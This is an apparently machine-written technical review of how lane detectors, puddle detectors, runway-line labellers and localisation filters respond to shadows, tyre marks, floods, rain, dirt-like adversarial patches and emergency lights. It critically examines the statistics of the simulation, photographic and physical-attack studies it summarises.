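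The number of scenes is a bigger weakness. Eight is a small sample of the 94, and the researchers don't describe choosing them at random. Driving each scene five times gives little information about other scenes. Even if the eight were a random sample, Apollo's six stops in eight scenes would be consistent with a true rate from about 35% to 97%. It is also unclear what the researchers counted for LMDrive, because no whole number of failures in 40 runs comes to 11.25%.

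Even so, a collision after tyre marks is hard to reconcile with an average accuracy loss of 2.59 points for road damage, or with the finding that a tyre mark made no noticeable difference to TaxiNet.

Average accuracy can fall only slightly even when a detector fails completely for a short time. The seven detectors scored about 80% accuracy on undisturbed versions of the road-damage scenes. If they missed every line in one frame out of 31 and did as well as before in the rest, their average would fall by 2.6 points. In a 300-frame recording, that is about ten frames, which would probably be consecutive as the car reaches a tyre mark. A car that follows the wrong line for ten consecutive frames has begun to leave its lane. Accuracy doesn't fall at all if the detector reports the tyre mark as an extra line while still finding the true ones.

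It also matters which line the detector misses. In an example from Sato and Chen, a detector misses the left line of the car's own lane but finds the far line of the next lane. The steering software may mistake the far line for the near one and move the car to the left. If the detector had missed the far line instead, its accuracy would have been the same, but the car would not have moved.

Sato and Chen measured how misleading the scores can be. They took 100 one-second clips of real driving, added a computed pattern that looks like dirt on the road, and redrew the camera images as the simulated car moved sideways. The pattern was a deliberate attack, but like a tyre mark it stayed in the same place on the road from frame to frame.

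| Detector | Accuracy under attack | F1 under attack | Average of the largest sideways deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 68% | 31% | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast (UFLD) | 60% | 21% | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 59% | 13% | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 51% | 14% | 0.72 m |

PolyLaneNet had the lowest F1 but kept the car closest to the centre. It fits a smooth curve to each line, and under attack its curves stayed roughly parallel to the true lines even when they were too far off to count as hits. For each detector, Sato and Chen also computed the correlation across clips between the scores and the car's deviation. Its magnitude was 0.55 to 0.65 on clean roads but never exceeded 0.28 under attack, so the scores were least informative on the disturbed roads. *LSM* (2024), which proposes a safety score for lane detection, reports a similar mismatch: one simulated town had the better F1 (0.42 against 0.29),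 while the other had the better safety score.

Sato and Chen suggest a substitute for full simulation that needs less computation. It calculates where the car would go if it followed the detected lines for one frame and then steered perfectly. When the lane detector was under attack, the results correlated with those of the full simulation at 0.93 to 0.97. A benchmark such as LanEvil++ could use this kind of score if it also recorded the car's position and the true centre of the lane.

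The 2.59-point figure and the collision may be compatible simply because they come from different networks. The seven detectors were trained on 40,000 images from CARLA, while OpenPilot uses its own network, built for real roads. The rendered images may have caused errors in that network even before the car reached a tyre mark. Without OpenPilot's failure rate on undisturbed scenes, nobody can tell how much the mark contributed to the collision.

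### Two table-top vehicles

Zhang and colleagues also built four of the routes as a table-top model and drove two small vehicles around them. An overhead lamp cast the shadows, and textured patches represented road damage. A run succeeded if the vehicle finished the route without a collision.

| Vehicle | Perception | Completed without disturbances | Completed with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
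| JetBot | LaneATT lane detector | 32 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| LIMO | vision-language models | 23 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, and here the light, surfaces and camera were real. The disturbances clearly caused failures on these routes. In JetBot's failed runs, shadows had partly hidden the edges of the lane, so LaneATT put the centre of the lane in the wrong place. LIMO's model instead gave commands that seemed sensible but were wrong for the situation.

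The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to cars. JetBot's steering has only three settings. It goes straight if the centre of the lane lies in the middle fifth of the image and turns otherwise, so a small shift across a boundary switches it between going straight and turning. At 0.2 m/s and two decisions a second, it travels 10 cm between decisions. A car's controller makes small corrections many times a second and can tolerate errors that JetBot can't. Both vehicles also failed often on the undisturbed routes, in 20% and 42.5% of runs, so they already had little margin for error. The published counts combine shadows and road damage, so they don't show whether one of them caused most of the failures.

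### Rendered roads and real ones

Most of this evidence comes from the CARLA simulator, so its value depends on the gap between rendered and real images. Zhang and colleagues measured this gap by training LaneATT on three sets of real road images and testing it on rendered ones. They then trained it further on rendered images and tested it again.

| Real training images | F1 on real test images | F1 on rendered test images | F1 on rendered test images after further training |
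|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple (highways) | 96.77 | 48.34 | 62.92 |
| CULane (difficult traffic) | 76.68 | 55.98 | 68.41 |
| LLAMAS | 93.74 | 58.26 | 66.95 |

They call the gap comparatively small because the further training lowered scores on the real test images by only 0.54 to 1.37 points. This shows that a detector can learn from rendered roads and remain nearly as accurate on real ones. But a fall from 96.77 to 48.34 suggests that the two kinds of image differ in ways that affect a detector, and the small drop after further training doesn't rule that out.

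The fall also overstates the simulation gap, because the rendered test set is itself hard. Most of its images contain a disturbance, and even a smaller LaneATT trained on CARLA images scored only 53.80 on the undisturbed images and 42.95 on the disturbed ones. The 9 to 15 points that real-trained detectors gained from training on rendered images are a better indication of the gap. That gain is still about as large as the average drop caused by a disturbance. When a detector built for real roads fails in CARLA, the rendering is therefore as plausible a cause as a disturbance such as a shadow.

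The gap is smaller in the other direction. A LaneATT model trained only on rendered images scored 91.56 on the real TuSimple images, about 5 points below the one trained on TuSimple. Training it on 100 real images as well closed half of that gap.

The 2024 paper has the best evidence that these disturbances matter outside the simulator. Zhang and colleagues filmed highways and city streets from a car in different weather and at different times of day, and picked out 1,400 images covering all 14 types of disturbance. Compared with normal images of corresponding scenes, the TuSimple-trained LaneATT lost 7.48 points of accuracy to road damage, 8.61 to traffic, 12.84 to reflections and 13.55 to shadows. The order is the same as for the seven detectors in CARLA, and every loss is larger.

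The sizes are less reliable than the order. The researchers chose the images by hand, and people who look for illusions tend to pick striking ones. A real road also can't offer the same view with and without a shadow at the same moment, so the paired images may differ in other ways. (They report, too, that a real car with driver assistance swerved noticeably in shadows, but a confidentiality agreement prevents them from giving details.)

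### Whether a network fails for the same reason

A detector's score could drop by the same amount in CARLA and on real roads for different reasons. It might react to the unnaturally crisp edge of a tyre mark on a rendered road and to the shine of the rubber on a real one. A remedy developed in the simulator would then address the wrong fault. Human ratings of realism don't show whether the causes match. In the LanEvil study, 100 volunteers rated rendered images 3.89 out of 5 for naturalness and real ones 3.98, although detectors responded to the two very differently.

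*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for *mechanism parity*, which means that a network relies on the same evidence in a real image and its synthetic counterpart. A program alters each image as little as possible until the network's output shifts by a set amount. The pixels that had to change most form a map of what the output depended on. The test then compares the maps for the real and synthetic images.

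They first checked that the method can detect when a network steers for the wrong reason. They trained one copy of a steering network to read the steering angle from a small patch planted in a corner of the image, and another to ignore the patch and use the road. On the test images, both copies agreed equally well with the original network's output, so comparing outputs could not distinguish them. Their maps differed, however. In the first copy's maps, the patch contained 3.5 times as much of the evidence as its area would predict, compared with 0.7 times in the second's.

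The researchers then had ten image generators each produce synthetic versions of 96 real street scenes. Three networks, which predicted steering, drivable area and lane lines, processed every real and synthetic image, giving 2,880 comparisons. In 426 of these (14.8%), the synthetic image and the network's output both met the study's standards for faithfulness, but the network relied on different parts of the image than it had in the real scene. For example, the networks relied less on the areas around poles and other upright roadside objects in synthetic images than in real ones.

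The 14.8% depends on how the researchers ranked the cases, and 13.5% would have met the same criteria if outputs and evidence were unrelated, so it does not measure the share of simulated results that are right for the wrong reason. The more useful finding is that agreement in output correlated only weakly with difference in evidence, at 0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. Whether the outputs matched was therefore almost no guide to whether the evidence did.

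The result for lane lines is the least certain of the three. When Safaei and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with a second method of locating the evidence, the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.87 for the drivable area but only 0.11 for lane lines. The synthetic images were also poor substitutes for real ones when tested on the lane-line network, whose outputs on the real and synthetic versions had an average agreement score of only about 0.12 out of 1. The images came from generators that redraw a whole street scene, not from CARLA, and contained no added shadows or tyre marks.

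The study therefore can't show whether LanEvil++ produces failures for the right reasons, but its method could be used to find out. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their routes as a tabletop model, they compared 50 frames from matching positions in CARLA and on the model. LaneATT's average accuracy was 71.1% on the rendered frames and 69.6% on those from the tabletop model, which they take to confirm that the copy is faithful. Evidence maps for the same frames would show whether the detector relied on the same shadow in both.

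## Photographs of wet roads, taxiways and runways

Photographs have no simulation gap because they record the real effects of water, rubber and low sun on light, including effects that nobody would have thought to program. However, the tester can't vary the water alone, because a photographer who returns on a dry day also finds different light and traffic. Floods are rare, so flood datasets come from a handful of places. Someone also has to label every picture, which is partly guesswork where water covers the line or a puddle fades into damp tarmac.

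Most research that uses photographs of standing water trains networks to detect the water rather than the lane. This task differs from lane keeping, but it shows how learned perception handles a surface whose appearance depends on its surroundings.

### Polarised light and two drives near Canberra

Light vibrates across its direction of travel. In *polarised* light, one direction of vibration dominates. Water reflects horizontal vibrations more strongly than vertical ones, so a puddle usually looks brighter through a filter that passes only the horizontal part. For a camera 1.5 m above the road, Fresnel's equations give these shares for water straight ahead:

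| Distance to the water | Horizontal vibrations reflected | Vertical vibrations reflected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 28% | 8% |
| 10 m | 51% | 30% |
| 20 m | 71% | 55% |

The gap stays at roughly 16 to 21 points, so the cue survives at distances where a driver could still use it.

To detect water on the ground, Nguyen and colleagues mounted a stereo camera on a car's roof, with a horizontal polarising film over the left lens and a vertical one over the right. They recorded a 1,360 m round trip on a country road and a 780 m one around a car park. Software aligned the two views of the ground and compared them pixel by pixel. A statistical model then used colour saturation, brightness and viewing angle to classify each pixel as water or not.

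The model found 91% of the water pixels on the road, but only 25% of the pixels it marked as water were water. This is partly because skylight is itself polarised. If 90% of the skylight falling on a puddle 5 m ahead vibrates vertically, the puddle reflects 0.9 × 8% = 7.2% of the light as vertical vibrations and 0.1 × 28% = 2.8% as horizontal ones, which reverses the usual difference between the two filters. When Nguyen and colleagues let the model account for the compass direction of each pixel relative to the car, precision on the road rose to 38%, while the share of water found fell to 86%. The change made almost no difference in the car park, which they attributed to trees blocking the sky. Wet ground also polarises light, and the model often marked it as a puddle.

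Cameras no longer need two lenses to measure polarisation. According to the survey *Pola4All* (2023), newer sensors record colour and linear polarisation in a single snapshot and work outdoors. *Polarimetric Imaging for Perception* (2023) describes such a camera on a vehicle, used to find drivable space and estimate depth rather than to find water.

To avoid needing a polarisation sensor, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PolarVis*, trained a network to predict polarisation from an ordinary colour photograph. They collected 10,000 sets of real images and used 7,500 for training. A separate car detector scored 86.3% with the predicted polarisation and 87.0% with the measured polarisation. But the predicted angle of polarisation was off by 25.7° on average, where a random guess would be off by 45°. Predictions from colour are also least reliable where colour misleads, as with a puddle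 that looks like tarmac, which is where a measurement would help most. The training images came mostly from a campus and all used a 47-millisecond exposure, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 65 cm.

### A network unit that looks for reflections

Learned puddle detection began in 2018, when Han and colleagues trained a neural network on the recordings from the same two drives. Of the 11,455 stereo images, they marked the water by hand in 985 left-hand ones, 357 from the road and 628 from the car park, to make a set called Puddle-1000. The left lens had the horizontal film, which strengthens reflections, so these images differ slightly from those of an ordinary car camera.

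Han and colleagues started from a standard network that labels every pixel and added a *reflection attention unit*. The unit relies on a fact about mirrors: an object and its reflection in flat water lie on a vertical line, so in a level photograph they fall in nearly the same column of pixels. The unit works on a feature map, a grid of numbers with which the network describes each part of the image:

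1. It divides the map into 16 horizontal bands and averages each band over pairs of neighbouring columns.
2. For each band, it makes a full-size map in which every position holds the band's average for that column.
3. It takes the difference between each of these maps and the original, which gives 16 difference maps. A small difference means that a spot resembles whatever lies in that band of its column.
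4. It stacks the difference maps on the original and passes them through another trained layer, which learns which patterns of differences indicate water.

In an invented example, a cloud has an average value of 0.9 and the trees below it 0.3. A patch of puddle that reflects the cloud, in the same column, has a value of 0.85, so it differs from the cloud by only 0.05. Dry tarmac at 0.5 differs from the cloud by 0.4 and from the trees by 0.2, so it matches neither. Because the values are averaged, a reflection can still match if it is blurred or the camera is slightly tilted. But the unit doesn't check that the object and its reflection are equally far from the waterline, so white paint below a white cloud would match too, and later layers would have to reject it by its shape.

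Water covers only about one in 62 pixels in the road images, so a network that never labels a pixel as water would classify about 98.4% of pixels correctly. Han and colleagues therefore used the F-measure, which combines precision and recall in the same way as the F1 score for lanes.

| Training images | Test images | No reflection units | Five extra ordinary layers | Five reflection units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
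| Road | Road | 57.85 | 55.76 | 70.11 |
| Car park | Car park | 74.05 | 78.56 | 81.67 |
| Both | Both | 70.62 | 63.44 | 76.91 |
| Car park | Road | 9.16 | | 31.43 |
| Road | Car park | 22.98 | | 36.60 |

The column with extra ordinary layers is a useful control, because a bigger network may do better because of its size alone. The reflection units beat this control by 14 points on the road, which is good evidence for the geometric idea, but by only 3 in the car park.

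The last two rows matter more to anyone who wants to use the network. Han and colleagues divided the frames of each drive at random into training and test images. If the labelled frames are evenly spaced, there is one every 3.8 m on the road and every 1.2 m in the car park, so a typical test image shows the same puddle as a nearby training image. When the network was tested at the site it had not been trained on, the score fell to between 31 and 37. The units also slowed the network from 0.06 to 0.32 seconds per image. They helped little when the water reflected nothing distinctive, and the network sometimes classified wet ground as puddles, as the polarisation model had done.

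Later networks have replaced this one. *AGSENet* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind LanEvil) drops the column-by-column search and uses self-attention, which compares features with one another and strengthens those that occur together. It also combines coarse and fine descriptions of the image to suppress the false edges that reflections create. The researchers corrected many wrong or missing labels in Puddle-1000 before testing.

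On the corrected set, AGSENet scored 92.38 and Han's network, retrained, scored 91.07. The new design thus added 1.3 points, while better labels and a different training procedure together raised Han's network 14 points above its original score. Nobody has measured how much each of those two changes contributed. Because the labels needed so much repair, results on this dataset can't show which of two good networks is better.

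Zhang and colleagues also photographed puddles at night in ten Chinese cities. They scored the networks by *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area that both the network and the labels mark as water, divided by the area that either marks. From the daytime set to the night set, AGSENet's IoU fell from 85.84% to 76.91% and that of Han's network from 83.61% to 70.93%. The night pictures were taken in different cities with different cameras, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to darkness.

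### The same roads, flooded and dry

Photographing the same place with and without a disturbance makes it easier to tell whether the disturbance causes a model's errors. The ACDC dataset of street scenes pairs each picture taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness with one of the same place in clear daylight. For *FRED*, Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) drove a car with cameras and a laser scanner up to flooded roads at five sites around Brisbane, and also recorded four of the sites when they were dry.

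They first tested how well networks find the water. Han's published code contained errors, so they rebuilt the reflection unit inside a newer network and trained it on data from one site, Mount Cotton. V-Flood is an existing network for measuring urban floods in video.

| Site | IoU, reflection unit | IoU, V-Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Cotton | 86.88 (training site) | 30.31 |
| Cambogan | 31.06 | 19.37 |
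| Dairy Creek | 6.93 | 43.42 |
| Holmview | 18.82 | 19.77 |
| Pullenvale | 17.99 | 19.53 |

Three other existing models never scored above 25. The sharp drop in scores away from Mount Cotton repeats what Han and colleagues saw between their two sites. It is probably larger here because Mount Cotton has puddles, while the other sites have floods or a running stream. One short recording is also very little training data, so these figures don't show how well a network trained on hundreds of floods could do. The scoring adds some noise too, because an image without water counts as 100 if the network marks none and as 0 if it marks even a small patch.

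The networks often missed distant water until close up, when a car has less room to stop. They also reported water on dry roads where the surface was uneven or shadowed, which could make a car brake unnecessarily. Shadows can therefore mislead water detectors as well as lane detectors, so adding a water detector to make a car safer also creates a new way for shadows to cause errors.

The second test used the matched runs to evaluate *visual place recognition*, which finds a vehicle's position by looking up the most similar picture in a collection with known locations. Malone and colleagues built the collection from one dry run per site, then matched pictures from a second dry run and the flooded run against it. All eight methods placed every dry picture within 10 m of its true position. On flooded roads, the average success rate fell by 5 to 8 percentage points for seven methods and by 18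 for the eighth.

The comparison is uneven, because the two dry runs took place on the same day, at Cambogan less than three minutes apart. The flooded pictures differ from the collection in date, weather and light as well as water. (The paper describes a gap of months between the flooded and dry visits, though the dates in the file names are between one day and five weeks apart.)

Pullenvale serves as a rough control. Only a small stream crossed the road there, and success fell by at most 3.3 points, even though the two visits were five weeks apart, judging by the file names. At Cambogan, the flood changed much more of the view, and success fell by between 10 and 39 points, though the file dates differ by only one day. If the date or the light were the main cause, we would expect the larger drop at Pullenvale. Malone and colleagues also attribute the difference to the amount of water, and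 the pattern supports them, though two sites are too few to prove it.

Neither test measures steering, but a vehicle that uses a stored map to find the lane under water must first know its own position, and its estimate of that position also becomes less accurate in deep floods.

### Lane lines in the rain

Few real images of wet roads are available for lane detection. TuSimple, the highway dataset used for many published scores, shows mostly clear daylight. CULane sorts its test images into groups that include night, shadow and dazzling light, but it has no matched images of the same roads in good conditions. Sang and Norris (2024) note in *Improved Generalizability of CNN Based Lane Detection in Challenging Weather* that CULane also lacks difficult rain scenes.

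Sang and Norris took five daytime clips from a collection filmed in rain in the United States and South Korea, marked the lane lines themselves, and tested three networks trained only on TuSimple. In a revision from March 2025, they report these accuracies:

| Network | Clear (TuSimple) | Mild rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLRNet | 96.78 | 85.32 | 61.00 |
| RESA | 96.78 | 84.48 | 58.93 |
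| Enet-SAD | 83.30 | 71.20 | 51.70 |

CLRNet lost 11 points in mild rain and 36 in heavy rain. The same design lost 4.7 points of accuracy to the rendered disturbances in LanEvil++, but its training and test images there came from the same simulator. The rain clips differ from TuSimple in country, camera and type of road as well as in weather. Every clip shows drops on the windscreen, which blur the whole view, and one of the heavy-rain clips includes a dark, cave-like stretch. An engineer therefore can't tell from the drop in score whether to worry about water on the road or on the windscreen.

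As a simple remedy, Sang and Norris used software to find sharp edges in each image and replaced the red and blue colour channels with the resulting edge map. Retraining CLRNet on these images raised its accuracy from 85.32 to 95.00 in mild rain and from 61.00 to 69.66 in heavy rain. So in mild rain, most of the lines the network had missed were still present in the image. In heavy rain much of the loss remained, either because the drops had removed the lines from the image or because the edge finder could not recover them.

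They also trained CLRNet ten times. Accuracy was 96.63 ± 0.14 in clear weather, 84.34 ± 17.17 in mild rain and 55.28 ± 30.36 in heavy rain. If these are standard deviations across the ten trained networks, as the description suggests, copies that score almost the same in clear weather differ greatly in rain. A developer who picks the copy with the best clear-weather score is then choosing its wet-weather behaviour more or less at random. A published heavy-rain score for a single trained network, including those in the table, could also easily have been 20 points higher or lower.

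### Yellow lines, white lines and tyre marks

Real images of taxiways exist too, though hardly any research measures how disturbances affect them. AssistTaxi contains more than 300,000 video frames from two small airports in Florida. In *ALINA*, Khan, Ganeriwala and colleagues used 60,249 of these frames, filmed in sunny and cloudy weather, to test a program that marks the taxiway lines so that people don't have to. The program uses colour thresholds rather than a neural network. A person outlines the area where the line should appear, and the program stretches the colours in that area to fill the available range. It keeps pixels with a saturation of at least 70 and a brightness of at least 170, both out of 255, then looks for columns with many such pixels and collects the connected pixels.

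The rule makes the program's response to disturbances fairly easy to predict. Rubber on bare tarmac is too dark to be mistaken for a line, but rubber on paint can darken the paint below the limit. A shadow that covers half the area can do the same. If sunlit paint has a brightness of 255 and shaded paint is 40% as bright, the shaded part has a brightness of about 100, which is too low to count as a line.

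Khan and colleagues report that the program found 98.45% of the line pixels, but they checked only 120 frames. They argue from the central limit theorem that these frames represent the whole set, but the theorem assumes a random sample, and they picked the frames by hand wherever the scene changed. The figure also leaves out false detections, so a bright patch marked as a line wouldn't lower it. A network trained on the program's labels would learn to miss the line wherever the program does.

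Most of the same researchers then tried the program on runways in *Runway vs. Taxiway* (Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025), which lists shadows, tyre marks and varying surfaces among the things that interfere with runway markings. Taxiway lines are yellow, but runway lines are white, which has so little saturation that the original limits would reject it. New limits helped only a little. The program missed lines, marked the horizon, and had trouble with the propeller in the foreground.

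Their solution was a small neural network that decides whether a picture shows a runway or a taxiway, so that each can have its own labelling program. It was right 99.5% of the time at this task, which doesn't involve finding lines. The researchers enlarged the dataset and changed the image processing several times in response to the validation results, so the final validation score is probably somewhat too high. They didn't score images with tyre marks or shadows separately, so their paper is evidence that people who work with real runway video regard these as a problem, but it doesn't establish how large the problem is.

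Datasets for landing don't fill this gap. LARD, the best known, combines views generated from Google Earth with a smaller number of frames from real landing videos. Its task is to find the whole runway from the air, and a skid mark is a tiny detail in such images.

### Combining many images into one position

All the scores so far treat each picture separately, but a moving vehicle can check each new image against where it was a moment ago. Prince, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation*, do this for a simulated Cessna, with images from X-Plane, not photographs. Their filter repeats four steps:

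1. It predicts the aircraft's new position from its last position, speed and heading.
2. A neural network sorts the pixels of the camera image into centrelines, hold-short lines and pavement.
3. A program uses a map of the airport to draw what the camera should see from five positions around the prediction.
4. The filter reduces the real and drawn views to 21 numbers each, compares them, and moves its estimate towards the positions that match best.

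Across 60 test runs, the median error was 0.07 m sideways and 1.95 m along the taxiway. The low sideways error is less impressive given that the filter began each run at the true position, with a stated sideways uncertainty of only 10 cm. In nine runs, the estimate was at least 10 m off at the end. Most of these runs were on long straights with no markings in view, where the pictures look the same from many positions. Water or rubber covering the centreline could cause similar errors.

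Like the steering controller, a filter largely cancels alternating errors but not lasting ones. A simplified filter might move its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new measurement. If the measurements alternate between 1 m too far left and 1 m too far right, the estimate settles within 0.11 m of the truth. If every measurement is 1 m too far left, the estimate is off by 0.2 m after one image, 0.67 m after five and 0.89 m after ten. At ten images a second, the error reaches 0.89 m in one second, and a puddle can stay in view for several.

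The map gives Prince and colleagues' method some protection that this simple filter lacks, since a bright streak of wet tarmac where the map has no line would match none of the drawn views well. It is unclear whether that is enough, because all their images show one airport between 9 am and 3 pm, and they leave bad weather and worn paint to future work.

The filter also estimates its own uncertainty, so an aircraft could in principle switch to another system when the camera becomes unreliable. If these estimates are accurate, a region with a stated 90% chance of containing the true position should contain it in about 90% of cases. The stated and actual percentages initially differed by 9.4 points on average, and a correction fitted to separate training runs reduced this to 4.5 points. Prince and colleagues warn that the correction is specific to the airport and conditions it came from. In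 one of their failed runs, poor visibility and a featureless surface led the filter to a wrong position, and its uncertainty estimate was too low.

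## Physical tests with painted marks, dirt, lights and mirrors

Researchers who study deliberate attacks choose a disturbance and its position, rather than photographing puddles where they happen to form, and then measure how a driving system responds. Their results show that some arrangement of paint, dirt or light can mislead a network, but not how often such an arrangement occurs by chance.

A designed pattern can succeed nearly every time even if accidental marks almost never do harm. Suppose a random black mark has a 0.1% chance of making a car leave its lane. A researcher who tries 3,000 random marks in a simulator then has a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful mark, and a search that uses the results of earlier tries needs fewer. We learn more about accidental marks from comparisons with random patterns and from tests of which features make a pattern harmful.

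### Black lines on a simulated road

In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) searched for black lines on the road that would make a self-driving car crash. They chose black lines because these resemble skid marks and would confuse few human drivers. The car's network turned each camera image directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. The tests took place in the CARLA simulator, so the lines were physical only in that they stayed in place on the road as the car approached.

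A pair of parallel lines can be described by its position, its angle and the gap between the lines. On a right-hand bend, the researchers tested a coarse grid of 375 pairs, and some caused collisions, all at angles between 90° and 115°. If all angles were equally likely, about one pair in seven would fall in that range, and not all of those would be in a harmful position. If 0° means along the road, the harmful lines ran roughly across it, more like a tar-filled crack or a joint between concrete slabs than like skid marks, which mostly run along the road.

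For a finer search, Boloor and colleagues used *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next pattern. It picks the pattern *δ* with the largest expected improvement, E[max(0, *f*(*δ*) − *y*)], where *f* is the score and *y* is the best score so far. They did 400 random runs and then 600 guided ones, which found successful patterns much faster than random search did. The table shows the guided runs that used the total absolute difference between steering with and without the lines as the score. A run can count in several columns.

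| Route | No violation | Entered the opposite lane | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left bend | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight | 22.7% | 77.3% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Right bend | 0% | 100% | 99.2% | 95.2% |

These percentages depend on the search as much as on the network. The network had learned to recover from a bad position, so when the score was the plain sum of the steering angles, a swerve and the correction back largely cancelled, and a crash scored almost the same as a normal run. With that score, 1% of the guided runs on the straight road had a violation, compared with 77% under the other score, and neither figure estimates the risk from an accidental mark.

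Boloor and colleagues also traced the network's strongest internal responses back to the image. On the clean right bend, the responses came mainly from the double yellow line, and the network steered right (+0.58). With the black lines in view, the responses came from those lines, and the network steered left (−0.18). On an ordinary left bend, the kerb produced a similar pattern of responses and a similar steering command (−0.24). The researchers infer that the network responded to the black lines as it would to a kerb, which is plausible but rests on one case. The network processed one image at a time, so it couldn't use earlier images to rule out a kerb that suddenly appeared.

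### Patches that look like dirt

Production systems are harder to mislead because they combine several images and limit how fast the steering can change. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed patterns to overcome both protections in OpenPilot, the driver-assistance system that steered into a wall in LanEvil's tyre-mark scene. The patterns look like grey stains on the patches that road crews stick over cracks. The team left the real lane lines visible and kept every stain darker than those lines, so the patterns couldn't work by adding a brighter false line.

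OpenPilot changes the steering angle by at most 0.25° every hundredth of a second. Even if one camera image led to a command of 90°, the steering would turn only 1.25° before the next image arrived. At 45 mph, that moves the car at most 0.3 mm sideways. A harmful pattern therefore has to shift the estimate in the same direction over many images, even as the car's drift changes the view. Stains that shift it in different directions would largely cancel out, which probably protects cars from most accidental dirt. The effects of a long repair with one consistent slant would not cancel in this way.

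Sato and colleagues tested their patterns on 80 scenes from recordings of real drives. A pattern succeeded if the car moved 0.735 m sideways on a highway or 0.285 m on a local road within 2.5 seconds, an average driver's reaction time. At least 97.5% succeeded, taking an average of 0.903 seconds or less (about 18 camera images). In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time. The researchers also replayed the effects of an attack in a real car, without laying a patch on the road. The car hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials, even with automatic emergency braking switched on.

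In a follow-up, *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) found that OpenPilot's confidence in the lane lines dropped sharply near a designed patch but stayed fairly stable near "ineffective noises". This suggests that not every disturbance on the road upsets the system. But the researchers had already classed those patterns as ineffective, so the result doesn't show what share of random stains would be harmless. The designed patch in their example was also 96 m long, much longer than an oil stain, though not longer than a resurfaced strip.

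OpenPilot plans its path as a weighted average of the left line, the right line and a path that the network predicts separately. The weights are confidence scores. Near the patch, confidence in the lines fell, so the predicted path counted for more, and that path veered to one side. Jiao and colleagues' remedy switches to a second network when confidence is low. This network estimates its own uncertainty as

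*σ*²_total = *σ*²_model + *σ*²_data,

where *σ*²_data represents noise in the images and *σ*²_model measures how much the estimates vary when random parts of the network are switched off. The planner then gives more weight to the more certain line, slows the car, and can reuse a more confident estimate from the previous 0.35 seconds. This reduced the sideways deviation by 55% to 90%.

The remedy does not require the dirt to be deliberate, and Jiao and colleagues think it could extend to ordinary interference from the environment. However, it starts only when the network's confidence drops, so it stays off if the network misidentifies a repair seam as a lane line with high confidence.

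### Random and optimised changes on newer systems

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated several older attacks on OpenPilot's driving network and on YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. They altered pixels in recorded images, not real roads, but the tests are still useful here because they included random noise. In one experiment, they changed only the part of the image that showed the car ahead and measured the error in its estimated distance.

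| Change to the image | Car within 20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.30 m | 0.01 m | 0.03 m | 0.14 m |
| FGSM (one optimisation step) | 18.34 m | 4.25 m | 3.92 m | 4.65 m |
| CAP-Attack (updated from frame to frame) | 29.62 m | 6.73 m | 6.42 m | 6.83 m |
| Auto-PGD (many optimisation steps) | 34.45 m | 8.43 m | 8.11 m | 8.49 m |

At close range, the strongest attack caused an error more than 100 times as large as the noise did. The older attacks therefore still work on this task, while random changes do almost no harm.

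The results were different for stop signs. YOLOv8 found 63% of them under random noise and 61% under FGSM, but 89% under Auto-PGD, the strongest attack on distance. So random disturbances aren't always milder than attacks. The comparison is rough, because the attacks have a fixed cap on how much each pixel can change and random noise doesn't.

The defences gave mixed results too. Replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours raised the share of stop signs found under random noise to 90%, but reduced the close-range distance error caused by the Auto-PGD attack only to 25.57 m. Random resizing and similar changes reduced that error to 5.04 m. But for cars 60 to 80 m away, under random noise alone, the same defence raised the error from 0.14 m to 24.18 m.

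Because Chen and colleagues used recorded images, their results do not show whether a dirty patch on a real road would still steer a newer version of OpenPilot out of its lane.

### Coloured light and emergency lights

In *RFLA*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) used coloured patches of reflected light to mislead image classifiers. They first added the patches digitally to 200 images of stop signs. One traffic-sign classifier changed its answer in 68.5% to 97.5% of cases, depending on the patch's shape, and another changed its answer every time.

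The physical success rates come from a different test, in which the researchers shone light on six printed pictures of general subjects and photographed them from 2 m away. The networks misclassified 81.25% of the photographs taken with reflected sunlight and 87.5% of those taken with a flashlight. Each percentage is based on 48 photographs of the same six pictures, so it is less certain than it would be with 48 different pictures. Wang and colleagues also show examples with a stop sign but report no physical success rate for signs.

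A patch moved around one image worked only in and near the area that the network relied on most. Colours close to the best one often worked too, and stronger patches worked better. A chance reflection from a window would therefore need to be in the right place, but it wouldn't need to be exactly the right colour.

Emergency lights can cause errors in camera-based perception, although they aren't designed to. After 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, Feldman, Shams and colleagues filmed cars fitted with emergency lights for *PaniCar* (2025). They used cameras from seven driver-assistance products, including a 2023 Tesla Model 3, and ran four public object detectors on the footage. They had no access to Tesla's detection software, so the study doesn't establish what caused the crashes.

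With the lights off, the detectors reported the car in the Tesla footage with a confidence above 0.9. With the lights on, confidence rose and fell in time with the flashing, about 1.3 times a second, and dropped below 0.4 for three of the four detectors. In one frame it was 0.03. Software normally discards detections below a chosen threshold, so the car could disappear from its output at those moments. Three programs that track objects from frame to frame failed to fill the gaps.

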